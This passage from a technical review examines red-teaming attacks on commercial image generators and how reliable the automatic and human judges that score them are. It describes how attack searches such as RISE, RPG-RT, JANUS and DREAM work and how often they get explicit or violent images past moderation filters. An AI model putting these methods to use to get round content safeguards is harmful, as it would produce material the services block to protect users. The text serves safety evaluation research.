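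As the run went on, MemJack succeeded on more of the photographs and needed fewer attempts for each success. Chen and colleagues consider this consistent with a memory that becomes more useful as it fills. Measuring performance over a whole run would be useful for ICER too, but the later photographs may have just been easier. Running the same photographs in a different order, or emptying the memory after each one, would separate the two explanations.

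## Comparisons of automatic judges with human labels

In most of the experiments so far, a program decided which images were unsafe, so its mistakes affect the success rates. MemJack's results changed little when other language models labelled the same answers, but models can agree and all be wrong. A stronger test compares a judge's labels with those of people who saw the same images.

### Precision, recall and kappa

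Three figures describe how a judge's labels compare with people's:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$TP$ counts the unsafe images that the judge flags, and $FN$ counts those it misses. $FP$ counts the safe images that it flags, and $TN$ counts those it passes. Precision is therefore the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the judge flags. Some studies combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ in an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

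Many papers report only how often the judge and people agree, which can hide a poor judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges of attacks on language models. One agreed with people on 85.5% of 330 answers. But only 73 of those answers were successful attacks, so labeling every attack a failure would have produced 78% agreement. The judge with 85.5% agreement had a precision of 64.7%, which works out to 30 false alarms among its 85 alarms.

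People also disagree with each other, and some of their agreement is luck. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person assigned their same number of "unsafe" labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 images as unsafe, but only 4 images are marked by both. They agree on 88% of the images, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.33. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups.

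### The RISE labelling study

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tested the judges used in earlier attack papers because they needed one to guide their own attack on commercial image generators. Team members sorted about 1,300 generated images into three categories (no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation), and only explicit violations counted as unsafe.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google. It scored each image from 0 to 1 against strict written criteria, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as unsafe. The team wrote the criteria for each category of harm based on the services' policies. They then ran small trial searches, looked at the images the judge had scored wrongly, and tightened the wording before freezing it for the main comparisons.

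The table shows precision and recall for nudity. InternVL2 is an open vision-language model, and CLIP-NSFW is a small classifier built on CLIP. The second column gives the share of labelled images that people called explicit.

| Source of the images | Explicit | Gemini | InternVL2 | NudeNet | Q16 | CLIP-NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.Ai | 137 of 258 | .87 / .76 | .70 / .83 | .88 / .55 | .58 / .87 | .70 / .95 |
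| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | .67 / .70 | .35 / .79 | .67 / .08 | .27 / .57 | .25 / .11 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 26 of 164 | .51 / .73 | .19 / .88 | .60 / .12 | .16 / .81 | .23 / .27 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 21 of 64 | .68 / .71 | .33 / .95 | .71 / .24 | .80 / .19 | .63 / .57 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 22 of 87 | .56 / .91 | .29 / .95 | .17 / .05 | .22 / .09 | .28 / .77 |

NudeNet flagged about six of the 189 DALL·E 3 images, four of them correctly, and missed the other 49 explicit images. InternVL2 caught 42 of the 53 explicit images but flagged about 120 images in total. Its precision of .35 is only slightly better than the .28 that flagging every image would give, and Q16's precision of .27 is no better.

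These errors distort a success rate in opposite directions. People labeled 28% of the DALL·E 3 images explicit, but the rate would be about 3% with NudeNet's labels and about 63% with InternVL2's. With Gemini's labels it would be 29%, which is close partly by luck, because Gemini's 18 false alarms roughly offset its 16 misses.

NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.Ai, where it caught over half of the explicit images with few false alarms. A likely reason is that the stricter services check finished images and withhold the obviously explicit ones, leaving those that are harder to classify. The team labelled no images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results don't show that NudeNet was equally inaccurate in older experiments with that model.

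The sampling probably makes Gemini's recall look better than it is. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose the main nudity images by Gemini's score and added extra ones from the high-scoring group. This hardly affects Gemini's precision, since all the images it flagged are in that group. But the images it missed are in the low-scoring groups, which are a smaller share of the labelled sample than of all the images the services produced.

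The human labels have weaknesses too. The annotators came from the author team and had minimal guidance, while Gemini received detailed criteria. Some of Gemini's apparent errors may therefore come from using a stricter or looser definition than the annotators did. Labels from outside annotators given the same written criteria as Gemini would show which disagreements come from bad judgement and which from different definitions.

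The annotators agreed moderately on nudity, with a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57 depending on the service, and less on everything else. The next table covers 433 images from DALL·E 3.

| Category | Explicit | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25 of 100 | .47 | .84 | 0.24 |
| Self-injury | 19 of 112 | .48 | .63 | 0.38 |
| Suicide | 19 of 91 | .47 | .37 | 0.34 |
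| Graphic violence | 25 of 130 | .53 | .84 | 0.37 |

About half of Gemini's alarms were false according to the majority of human labelers. The labelers agreed so little that some of these alarms must reflect unclear cases rather than mistakes by Gemini. For instance, whether a red liquid is blood can depend on what else is in the picture.

Scores for the same judge and category also vary with the mix of images. Gemini's precision on self-injury was .48 for DALL·E 3 but .93 for Nano Banana 2, where people labeled 64 of 100 images explicit. InternVL2 even beat Gemini on the Nano Banana 2 images, with an F1 score of .79 against .71, but a judge that flagged all 100 images would have scored .78.

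Results also depend heavily on the threshold. In a slightly different sample of 177 DALL·E 3 images, Gemini flagged about 70 at a threshold of 0.7, with a precision of .59 and a recall of .77. At 0.8 it flagged only five, all correctly, and its recall fell to .09. This change in threshold would have lowered a reported rate from about 39% to 3%.

Newer or larger models weren't always better judges. On 582 images of sexual content, Gemini 3 Flash had a precision of .82 and a recall of .76, and its F1 was higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was so strict about what counted as a violation that its recall was .30. GPT-4.1 refused to score 242 of the images. Counting those refusals as "safe" would miss any violations in those images, and dropping them would measure the judge only on the images it scored.

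### Other tests of image-safety judges

The broadest comparison is an older one, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which collected 12,932 images from the web and Lexica. Three of the authors labelled the images in 11 categories, with a kappa of 0.47. After dropping 2,786 images they couldn't classify, they tested five conventional classifiers, including NudeNet and Q16, and three built on vision-language models.

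The judges did best on sexual and shocking images, with average F1 scores close to 0.8. For hate, harassment and self-harm, the average was below 0.6. GPT-4V was the strongest overall but missed some hateful symbols, such as neo-Nazi tattoos. Classifiers trained only on photographs, including NudeNet, did worse on generated images, where they had trouble with artistic styles and grids of pictures. Many existing attack results rely on these judges, which date from 2024.

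Three more recent checks show that a modern judge can agree well with people on a particular set of images:

- Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated images, with a kappa of 0.786. OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with their final labels on 89.2%, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker on 59.0%.
- *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared GPT-4.1-mini with the majority of three experts on 120 cases. They agreed on 84.2% when deciding whether an image obeyed a particular user's list of banned content. The model was slightly stricter than the experts.
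- GPT-4.1-mini also did well in the comparison by Kharlapenko and colleagues, with a precision of .76 and a recall of .81 on sexual content.

Leng and colleagues chose the Moderation API for their comparison of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with multimodal language models because of the 89.2% agreement. They repeated the comparison with Unsafe Diffusion and report the same trend, which holds on average but not for every model. On the long, descriptive prompts, the Moderation API rated all five multimodal models less safe than the two Stable Diffusion models. Unsafe Diffusion flagged 31% of the images from one of the five, Janus, compared with 38% and 34% for the Stable Diffusion models.

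### One set of attacks under three judges

Ma and colleagues scored every attack in their ADVPIE experiments with three judges, so their results show the effect of changing the judge. The table shows the results on FLUX.1-schnell. The last column comes from a separate study in which three people examined 220 prompt-image pairs for each method and model. A pair counts if at least two of them found the prompt harmless and the image harmful.

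| Method | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT, modified | 49.34% | 40.50% | 0.88% | 5.0% |
| ART | 43.82% | 31.36% | 0.77% | 5.5% |
| ADVPIE | 58.71% | 49.64% | 1.21% | 11.0% |

FLIRT's attacks on FLUX succeeded almost half the time or less than 1% of the time, depending on the judge. SafeSearch's figure is low partly because it is designed mainly to detect adult and violent content, and most of the experiment's 11 categories fall outside that scope.

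The human and automatic figures are not directly comparable. An automatic success needed only one unsafe image out of three, whereas people judged individual prompt-image pairs. For a pair to count as a success, people also had to judge the prompt harmless, which OpenAI's Moderation API did in the automatic test. Still, counting rules alone can't easily explain a drop from 49% to 5%, so Gemma probably flagged many images that most people would have considered safe.

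ADVPIE ranked first under all four standards, so that result is much more reliable than any of the rates. The order of the other methods is less stable. FLIRT was ahead of ART under every automatic judge but slightly behind it under the human majority.

### When violations are rare

The samples above contained many unsafe images, because researchers need enough of them to measure recall. A well-protected service produces far fewer, and the same judge then does much worse.

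Suppose a service produces 10,000 images, of which 2% are unsafe, and the judge has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The judge flags 140 of the 200 unsafe images and 294 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only about a third of the 434 flagged images are unsafe, and the reported unsafe rate is 4.3%, more than double the true rate.

Even a judge that agrees well with people can have low precision when unsafe outputs are rare. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) compared a judge of text answers with three people who didn't know which model had produced each answer or how the judge had scored it. In this sample, where 64% of the answers were unsafe, the judge had a precision of 94.85%, a recall of 92.08% and a false-alarm rate of 8.89%. If only 2% had been unsafe, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 17%.

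*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automatic judges flagged 352 of 1,435 text answers to harmless requests, about 7.8 times as many as people considered harmful. Based on the published error rates, only about 26 of the 352 flags were correct.

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the count. Let $\pi$ be the true share of unsafe images, $r$ the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $q$ the share that the judge flags. Then

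$$q=\pi r+(1-\pi)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

In the example, $(0.0434-0.03)/(0.70-0.03)$ gives back the true rate of 2%.

When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate, because most of $q$ is false alarms. If the tester assumed a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 3%, the formula would give 3.4%, and if they assumed 4%, it would give 0.5%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3% to within half a point takes about 4,500 labelled safe images, and the DALL·E 3 nudity sample had 136. If the judge flags a smaller share of images than its assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, and if recall equals the false-alarm rate, it is undefined.

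It also can't be applied directly to a rate per prompt. With three images per prompt and independent errors, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate per image would flag at least one image for 8.7% of prompts whose images were all safe. The tester would need to measure the judge's error rates on whole groups of three images.

For categories other than nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues mostly used a simpler adjustment, multiplying the flagged share by Gemini's precision. This lowered the rate for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2 from 54.9% to 20.9%. The adjustment accounts for false alarms but not for violations that Gemini missed. The precision was also measured on single images but applied to a count of prompts, and a prompt with several flagged images has several chances to include a real violation.

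People can remove the false alarms without a formula by checking every flagged image. To estimate the misses, they also need to check a random sample of the unflagged images, which is slow when violations are rare. In the example, 60 of the 9,566 unflagged images are unsafe, so a sample of 500 would contain about three.

### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

The correction formula assumes that the judge's error rate is the same in the test as in the labelled sample. A red-teaming search breaks this assumption because it favours images that the judge flags, including safe ones flagged by mistake.

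Suppose most of the false alarms from the judge in the example come from one kind of harmless scene, such as spilled red drinks misclassified as blood, and the judge flags 60% of those scenes. Such scenes are uncommon in a random sample, and the overall false-alarm rate is 3%. But a search that tries one of them gets a high score, generates variations on it and keeps getting high scores. Eventually every image may show a spilled drink. Although none of these images are unsafe, the judge then flags 60% of them, and the correction formula estimates that 85% are unsafe.

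Kharlapenko and colleagues saw something similar when they reran earlier attack methods. One run scored 100% under its own judge but 0% under the calibrated Gemini judge. Their labelled images came from their own attack pipeline, so the precision they measured already reflects some of the judge's errors that a search finds. A new search could still find different errors, so they had people check their main results.

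Adding a second automatic judge only partly protects against errors, because judges often make the same mistakes. On the 582 images of sexual content, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Given their precision and recall, they would have agreed on only about 70% if their errors had been independent. Some of the shared errors may be on borderline images, which the human labels counted as safe. Either way, if a search finds an image that Gemini misjudges, there is a good chance that GPT-4.1-mini will misjudge it too.

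A search does not always inflate its score by exploiting the mistakes of the judge that guides it. Gemma guided ADVPIE's search, yet on FLUX, ADVPIE scored only 9 points higher under Gemma than under LLaVA Guard. ART, which Ma and colleagues ran with its original models, scored 12 points higher under Gemma, so Gemma seems to flag more images in general. Twenty rounds may also be too few for a search to start exploiting a judge's mistakes.

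Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether classifier errors could undermine FLIRT by flipping a share of the classifiers' labels at random during attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without added noise, attacks using the scoring rule succeeded 93.2% of the time with the same seed prompts. The last column shows what the rate would be if the attacks were as successful as before and only the recorded labels changed.

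| Labels flipped | Reported success rate | Expected from the flipping alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 87.9% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 77.6% | 75.9% |

The reported rates are close to the expected ones, so the noise seems to have done little harm to the search itself. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that their findings hold despite flaws in the classifiers. But random flips are the kind of error that harms a search least. If a flip makes a harmless picture count as a success, the next picture like it will probably get the correct label, so the search can't learn to produce more. Q16 and NudeNet make systematic errors, and a search can exploit the same error repeatedly. Checking whether FLIRT did so would require people to label the images it found.

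### Whose standard the labels follow

All of these comparisons treat people's labels as the truth, usually by taking a majority vote, but the choice of voting rule can greatly change the result. On FLUX, 0.6% of FLIRT's attacks counted as successful if all three annotators had to agree, 5.0% if two were enough, and 30.5% if one was enough. The annotators disagreed this much even though they had discussed examples beforehand to settle on a shared interpretation.

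Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied whether such disagreement was related to raters' backgrounds. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, where participants had submitted them as unsafe. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found a pair and, separately, how harmful they thought others would find it.

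The overall reliability of the ratings was 0.24, where 1 means full agreement. This is lower than it would be for ordinary images because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked pairs on which the submitter and five trained raters disagreed.

Raters' backgrounds made a measurable but modest difference. When rating harm to themselves, women gave the higher score than men with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 for the largest gap between age groups. The gender and ethnic differences narrowed when people estimated how others would react. Some groups defined by more than one trait were more cohesive. For example, young Black raters agreed with each other nearly 40% more than with everyone else. But overall reliability was so low that people within a group must still have disagreed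 a great deal.

Trained raters differ from the public in what they consider unsafe, not only in how consistently they judge. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found the most disagreement over images that reflect social biases, which a diverse group of raters often flagged as unsafe and experts rated safe. The two groups disagreed less over sexual and violent images, though experts rated some violent images unsafe that the diverse group considered safe.

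Which labels to use depends on the purpose of the test. A tester checking whether a service enforces its own rules needs raters who know those rules and apply them as written. If the question is whether the images harm the people who see them, the ratings should come from those people, though a majority vote can hide a group that objects strongly. An automatic judge trained or prompted to match one of these standards will look inaccurate when measured against the other, particularly on hateful and stereotyped images.

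## Human-verified attacks on commercial systems

Commercial services are harder to test than Stable Diffusion with one added safeguard, where the attacker knows what the safeguard is and can generate as many pictures as their hardware allows. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, products such as DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 combine a classifier that checks the prompt, a model trained to avoid prohibited content, and another classifier that checks the finished picture. The companies don't publish the details and often change them. Testers pay for their queries and get back only a picture or a refusal.

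Commercial systems change often, which makes results hard to compare. A prompt that once worked may fail a few months later because the company has blocked it, so two studies of DALL·E 3 can report different results and both be correct.

Successful attacks are also rare, which is a problem for methods that learn from them, such as FLIRT and ICER. When few pictures are unsafe, most of those the judge flags may be false alarms, so the search would learn mainly from the judge's mistakes.

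### RPG-RT and FGPI under a second judge

Cao and colleagues designed RPG-RT, their method that learns from refusals as well as pictures, for services with unknown filters. In each round, an open language model called Vicuna-7B writes 30 variants of every prompt, and the target returns a picture or a refusal for each. The basic ranking leaves many ties, for example between two safe pictures. To break them, RPG-RT trains a small network to split a picture's CLIP embedding into a harmful part, $f_n$, and a part for everything else, $f_s$. The score of a variant $P_i$ that produces picture $x_i$ is

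$$\text{score}(P_i)=f_n(x_i)+2\,\text{sim}\big(f_s(x_i),f_s(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a picture that an unprotected model draws from the original prompt. RPG-RT averages the similarity over several such pictures. The second term discourages the language model from writing prompts that produce unrelated scenes. Fine-tuning then makes the language model more likely to write the better variant in each pair, and the next round begins.

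Cao and colleagues used DALL·E 3 to generate 30 pictures for each of ten nudity prompts. NudeNet flagged 94 of the 300 pictures (31.33%), compared with 4.67% with SneakyPrompt and none with FLIRT.

FGPI (Xu et al., 2025) also trains a language model to write attacks. A vision-language model's feedback on earlier attempts guides the rewriting, and the results become training data. Its reported success rate on DALL·E 3 was 85.71%.

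Kharlapenko and colleagues reran both methods and the curiosity-driven method of Hong and colleagues. They scored each run first with the kind of judge that the method itself uses, and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had calibrated against human labels. In this table, the RPG-RT run attacked a commercial product, while the other two attacked FLUX.2, an open model, behind a permissive filter.

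| Method | Target | Success under its own judge | Success under Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images in 990 calls (0.3%) |
| FGPI, reimplemented | FLUX.2 | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| Curiosity-driven | FLUX.2 | 100% | 0% |

One RPG-RT figure is based on prompts and the other on images. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so measured by prompts, the drop is from 52% to at most 9%. Both judges scored the same images, so changes to DALL·E 3 can't explain the drop.

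The 52% is also less impressive because each prompt had 30 pictures. If one flagged picture was enough for a prompt to count as a success, flagging about 2.4% of pictures at random would be enough to reach 52% of prompts. Cao and colleagues reported a success rate of 31.33% of pictures, so the rerun probably did much worse than the original experiment even by NudeNet's count. Their ten prompts are not public, and the 33 replacements may have been weaker. DALL·E 3 may also have become stricter, or 990 pictures may have been too few for training. The rerun shows that NudeNet greatly overstated its success, but not how many of the 94 original pictures were real violations.

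Using Gemini as the judge during training helped all three methods. On the same targets as before, the share of images that Gemini flagged rose from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI and from 0% to 13% for the curiosity-driven method. The weak results were therefore partly due to poor judges, but RPG-RT rarely succeeded on DALL·E 3 even with a better one.

### Other attacks on DALL·E 3

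Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three more methods, SneakyPrompt and two newer prompt-rewriting methods, PGJ and MACPrompt, and all three failed on DALL·E 3. On the open models from the original experiments, the reruns succeeded 100%, 96% and 92% of the time, close to the published 100%, 100% and 96%. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% under both their own judges and human review, so the choice of judge can't explain the failure. The close match on open models suggests that the reruns were sound, although PGJ and MACPrompt needed a different language model because the original ones now refuse the task.

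*JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) also found that these attacks rarely work on DALL·E 3. It tested 200 prompts written by users of an image-sharing site and generated up to eight pictures from each rewritten prompt. According to an automatic detector, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 0.72% of prompts and PGJ on 2.13%.

Their own method, JANUS, uses no language model. It builds two probability distributions over prompts, $N_t$ around the unsafe original and $N_c$ around a copy without the openly unsafe words, and samples from a mixture:

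$$p_\alpha=\alpha N_t+(1-\alpha)N_c$$

The search then adjusts only the number $\alpha$. A high $\alpha$ gives more explicit prompts, which the filters block, while a low $\alpha$ gives prompts that pass the filters but produce harmless pictures. The reward for a prompt is the picture's unsafety score if it gets through and zero if a filter blocks it. A further term in the reward keeps the prompts varied.

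JANUS succeeded on 43.15% of prompts against Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with safety filters, but on only 3.39% against DALL·E 3. The DALL·E 3 figure may be too high, because another table in the same paper lists 1.39%, and multiplying the published pass rates for the text and image filters gives 1.6%. JANUS never succeeded against DALL·E 3 with only one image per prompt.

Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own version of JANUS because its code and starting prompts weren't available. Their version failed on DALL·E 3 with three sets of 40 prompts. This doesn't contradict the original result, because all 120 prompts would fail about 19% of the time if the true success rate were 1.39%.

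Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, train a language model with 27 billion parameters to generate many different prompts that break a target, instead of improving one prompt at a time. The training objective rewards both success and variety. Because gradients can't pass through a closed service, DREAM builds on a standard method that estimates them from small random changes to the language model's weights:

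$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\epsilon z)-L(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $z$ is a random direction, $\epsilon$ is a small step, and $L$ is the loss, which depends on the pictures the target generates. A single estimate is very noisy, so DREAM averages several and combines them with estimates from earlier steps.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a single filter, 57% to 67% of DREAM's sexual prompts produced an unsafe image within three tries, depending on the filter, according to an automatic detector. Li and colleagues also describe cases in which DREAM's prompts worked on DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Ideogram and DeepAI. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 of the published prompts, with Gemini as the judge, only 0.8% succeeded on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2.

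This tested whether the prompts transfer, because DREAM had found them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training it directly against DALL·E 3 might work better but would be expensive, since about 300 training steps with 32 prompts each need at least 9,600 pictures, not counting the repeated estimates.

Kharlapenko and colleagues list ICER among the methods with reported success on DALL·E 3 but did not rerun it, so their study does not test the claim by Chin and colleagues that over 30% of ICER's prompts transfer to DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. The study also leaves out Midjourney, which has no public interface suitable for controlled tests. For a wider view of attacks and defences, it refers readers to JailbreakDiffBench, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published in 2025.

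### Changing only the moderation threshold

Commercial products differ from open models in many ways, so it is rarely clear what stopped a failed attack. To isolate one difference, Kharlapenko and colleagues put FLUX.2 behind OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores prompts and images for sexual content and blocks those above a threshold. They then lowered the image threshold from a permissive 0.85 to a strict 0.05 without changing the image model.

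The table gives the percentage of images that Gemini flagged as violations.

| Attacker | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without training | 2.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| FGPI, own judge | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI, trained with Gemini | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven, trained with Gemini | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

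With its own judge, FGPI did hardly better than a language model with no training. Training with Gemini produced a real improvement at the permissive threshold but none at the strict one. The attackers had apparently learned what a permissive filter lets through, which did not help against a strict filter in front of the same model.

Training directly at the strict threshold failed because it had so few successes to learn from. The team collected training data for FGPI from 312 starting scenarios. At the permissive threshold, 1,444 calls produced 51 images that Gemini flagged. At the strict threshold, 1,550 calls produced three flagged images, some of which may have been false alarms.

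The zeros don't prove that success is impossible. The FGPI tests used 75 prompts with five rewrites each, and if those 375 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.8% could have gone unseen. Even at that rate, an attacker would have few successes to learn from.

RPG-RT can start training without any successes because it also learns from failed attempts, but it depends heavily on its starting prompts, or seeds. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that most of its successful prompts repeated or slightly rearranged pieces of human-written prompts. Prompts from the same seed had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. When the team started from simpler seeds, whether more or less explicit than the originals, Gemini found no successes. The seeds therefore appear to account for most of RPG-RT's success on DALL·E 3.

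### Evolving strategies instead of prompts

Kharlapenko and colleagues designed RISE for targets that block almost every attempt. ICER reuses particular prompts, while RISE reuses strategies, which are written instructions for turning a scenario (a short description of who is doing what and where) into prompts. One strategy can produce many prompts for many scenarios, so a few successes can make it look promising even if most of its prompts fail.

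The main version uses Qwen3-32B, an open language model that someone has modified so that it rarely refuses. The model both revises the strategies and writes the prompts, without any further training. The search runs as follows:

1. Sixteen separate groups, called islands, each start with a different variation on one short, general strategy.
2. On each island, the software picks an existing strategy as a parent. The language model revises it after reading its recent prompts, their scores and the judge's reasons.
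3. The new strategy gets a short trial, with one prompt per scenario and three pictures per prompt. If it scores more than 0.05 below its parent, the software drops it. Otherwise it gets a full evaluation and joins the island's archive.
4. Every ten steps, one strategy from each island moves to another island. The best strategy always stays, so that the leading island's approach doesn't take over too early.
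5. Every seven steps, the language model updates a summary of what has worked and failed on all the islands, with up to five recommendations for later revisions.

A prompt's score is the highest score Gemini gives any of its three pictures. A strategy's fitness $F$ is the average of its three best prompt scores. Suppose one strategy has three prompts that score 0.9 and twelve that score 0, while another has fifteen that score 0.3. RISE gives the first strategy a fitness of 0.9 and the second 0.3. Averaging all the prompts would rank the second strategy higher, 0.3 to 0.18, although none of its prompts came close to working.

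The chance that the software picks strategy $\pi$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w(\pi)=\frac{\sigma\big(10\,(F(\pi)-\text{median}(F))\big)}{1+n_\pi}$$

where $n_\pi$ counts how often it has been a parent before, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A strategy with a fitness 0.2 above the median starts with a weight of 0.88, against 0.5 for an unused strategy at the median. After one use its weight halves to 0.44, so the search soon moves on to other parents.

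The first stage uses 2,500 calls to the target, each for one picture. The software then freezes the five best strategies and spends another 1,500 calls on prompts from them. A bandit algorithm called UCB1 divides the calls by repeatedly choosing the strategy with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the strategy's average reward so far, $n_i$ is its number of trials and $N$ is the total number of trials. The second term is a bonus for strategies with few trials. It serves the same purpose as Thompson sampling in ICER, but without random draws. The scenarios still change during this stage, because the language model regularly generates new ones based on which earlier ones scored well.

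### Which parts of RISE matter

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the components on FLUX.2 with the strict filter, using Gemini as the judge. In one batch of runs with 2,500 calls each, RISE succeeded on 3.67% of prompts. When the same search evolved individual prompts instead of strategies, it succeeded on 0.9%, and the prompts were about half as varied. At three calls per prompt, RISE had roughly 31 successes and the prompt-level search had seven or eight. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although each figure comes from a single run.

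In a separate set of smaller runs, the baseline success rate was 2.87%. It fell to 0.92% when fitness was the average over all prompts, to 0.56% when strategies couldn't move between islands, and to 0.20% when the language model received no scenarios. Updating the shared summary every three steps instead of every seven gave a rate of 2.06%, but that difference could easily be noise because there were so few successes.

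When the team replaced RISE's starting strategy with a minimal instruction and removed the advice on how to vary strategies, the success rate fell from 3.67% to 0.3%. This result shows that RISE relies on general advice written by people, as well as the violation criteria and handful of scenarios that the paper names as the only human input. RISE still needs no examples of successful attacks, so it depends less on seeds than RPG-RT does.

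Other open language models did nearly as well as Qwen, with rates of 2.8% to 3.3%. Further training was less useful. It raised a private language model's success rate on FLUX.2 from 3.91% to 6.82%, but the gain did not clearly carry over to DALL·E 3, where the trained version scored 5.35% and the untrained version 6.19%.

### Confirmed nudity on four products

The next table gives RISE's results for nudity. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of its three pictures counts as a success. The human-verified columns count only pictures that people labelled as explicit violations.

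| Product | First stage, Gemini | First stage, human-verified | Second stage, Gemini | Second stage, human-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | Not run | Not run |

In the second stage, people confirmed between 55% and 65% of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes. The human-verified rates are probably a little low, because people checked only the pictures Gemini flagged as likely violations, and Gemini would have missed some.

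The second stage covered about 500 prompts per product, so GPT-Image-2's 3.27% represents about 16 successful prompts. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points for GPT-Image-2 and about 3 for DALL·E 3. The real uncertainty is larger because all the prompts for a product come from five strategies, and a different first stage might have produced better or worse strategies. GPT-Image-2 was also tested on its default moderation setting, which is the stricter one. DALL·E 3 dates from 2023, so its higher rate is weak evidence about the newer products.

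These rates apply to a persistent attacker who has already made 2,500 calls to find out what works. They aren't estimates of how often ordinary users see such pictures, or even of how often a determined person would succeed on a first attempt.

RISE also has an advantage over RPG-RT in this comparison, because it can move towards scenarios that work, while RPG-RT has to rewrite the prompts it receives. The difference in counting doesn't explain the gap, though, because RISE's Gemini success rate of 24.44% per prompt on DALL·E 3 means that at least 8.1% of its pictures were successes, compared with 1.7% for RPG-RT when it trained with the same judge.

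The study is a preprint from the company White Circle, whose own team labelled the pictures. Labellers who know a study's aim may be more inclined to see violations, though counting only explicit violations partly protects against this.

The comparisons with earlier methods are also best-effort. FGPI and JANUS had no public code, and several other methods depend on unreleased seed prompts. A method that failed in the reruns might have done better with its original seeds.

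Outsiders can't check the human-verified rates directly, because Kharlapenko and colleagues withhold the successful strategies, the final prompts and the unsafe pictures to prevent misuse. They plan to release the search code, the FLUX.2 test system and the judging criteria for three categories. Other researchers could then repeat the search, but a different result on a commercial system might only mean that its filters had changed.

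### Violence, self-injury, hate and suicide

For other kinds of content, people checked only samples of the pictures. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of prompts that Gemini counted as successes. The second figure is that share multiplied by Gemini's precision on the labelled sample, except for self-injury on DALL·E 3, where people reviewed all the flagged pictures.

| Product | Self-injury | Graphic violence | Hate | Suicide |
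|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 1.8% / 0.9% | 10.1% / 5.4% | 69.9% / 32.9% | 21.4% / 10.1% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 50.5% / 47.0% | 54.9% / 20.9% | 33.6% / 21.3% | 15.0% / 9.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 14.3% / 11.2% | 38.1% / 19.1% | 51.7% / 31.0% | 12.3% / 7.4% |

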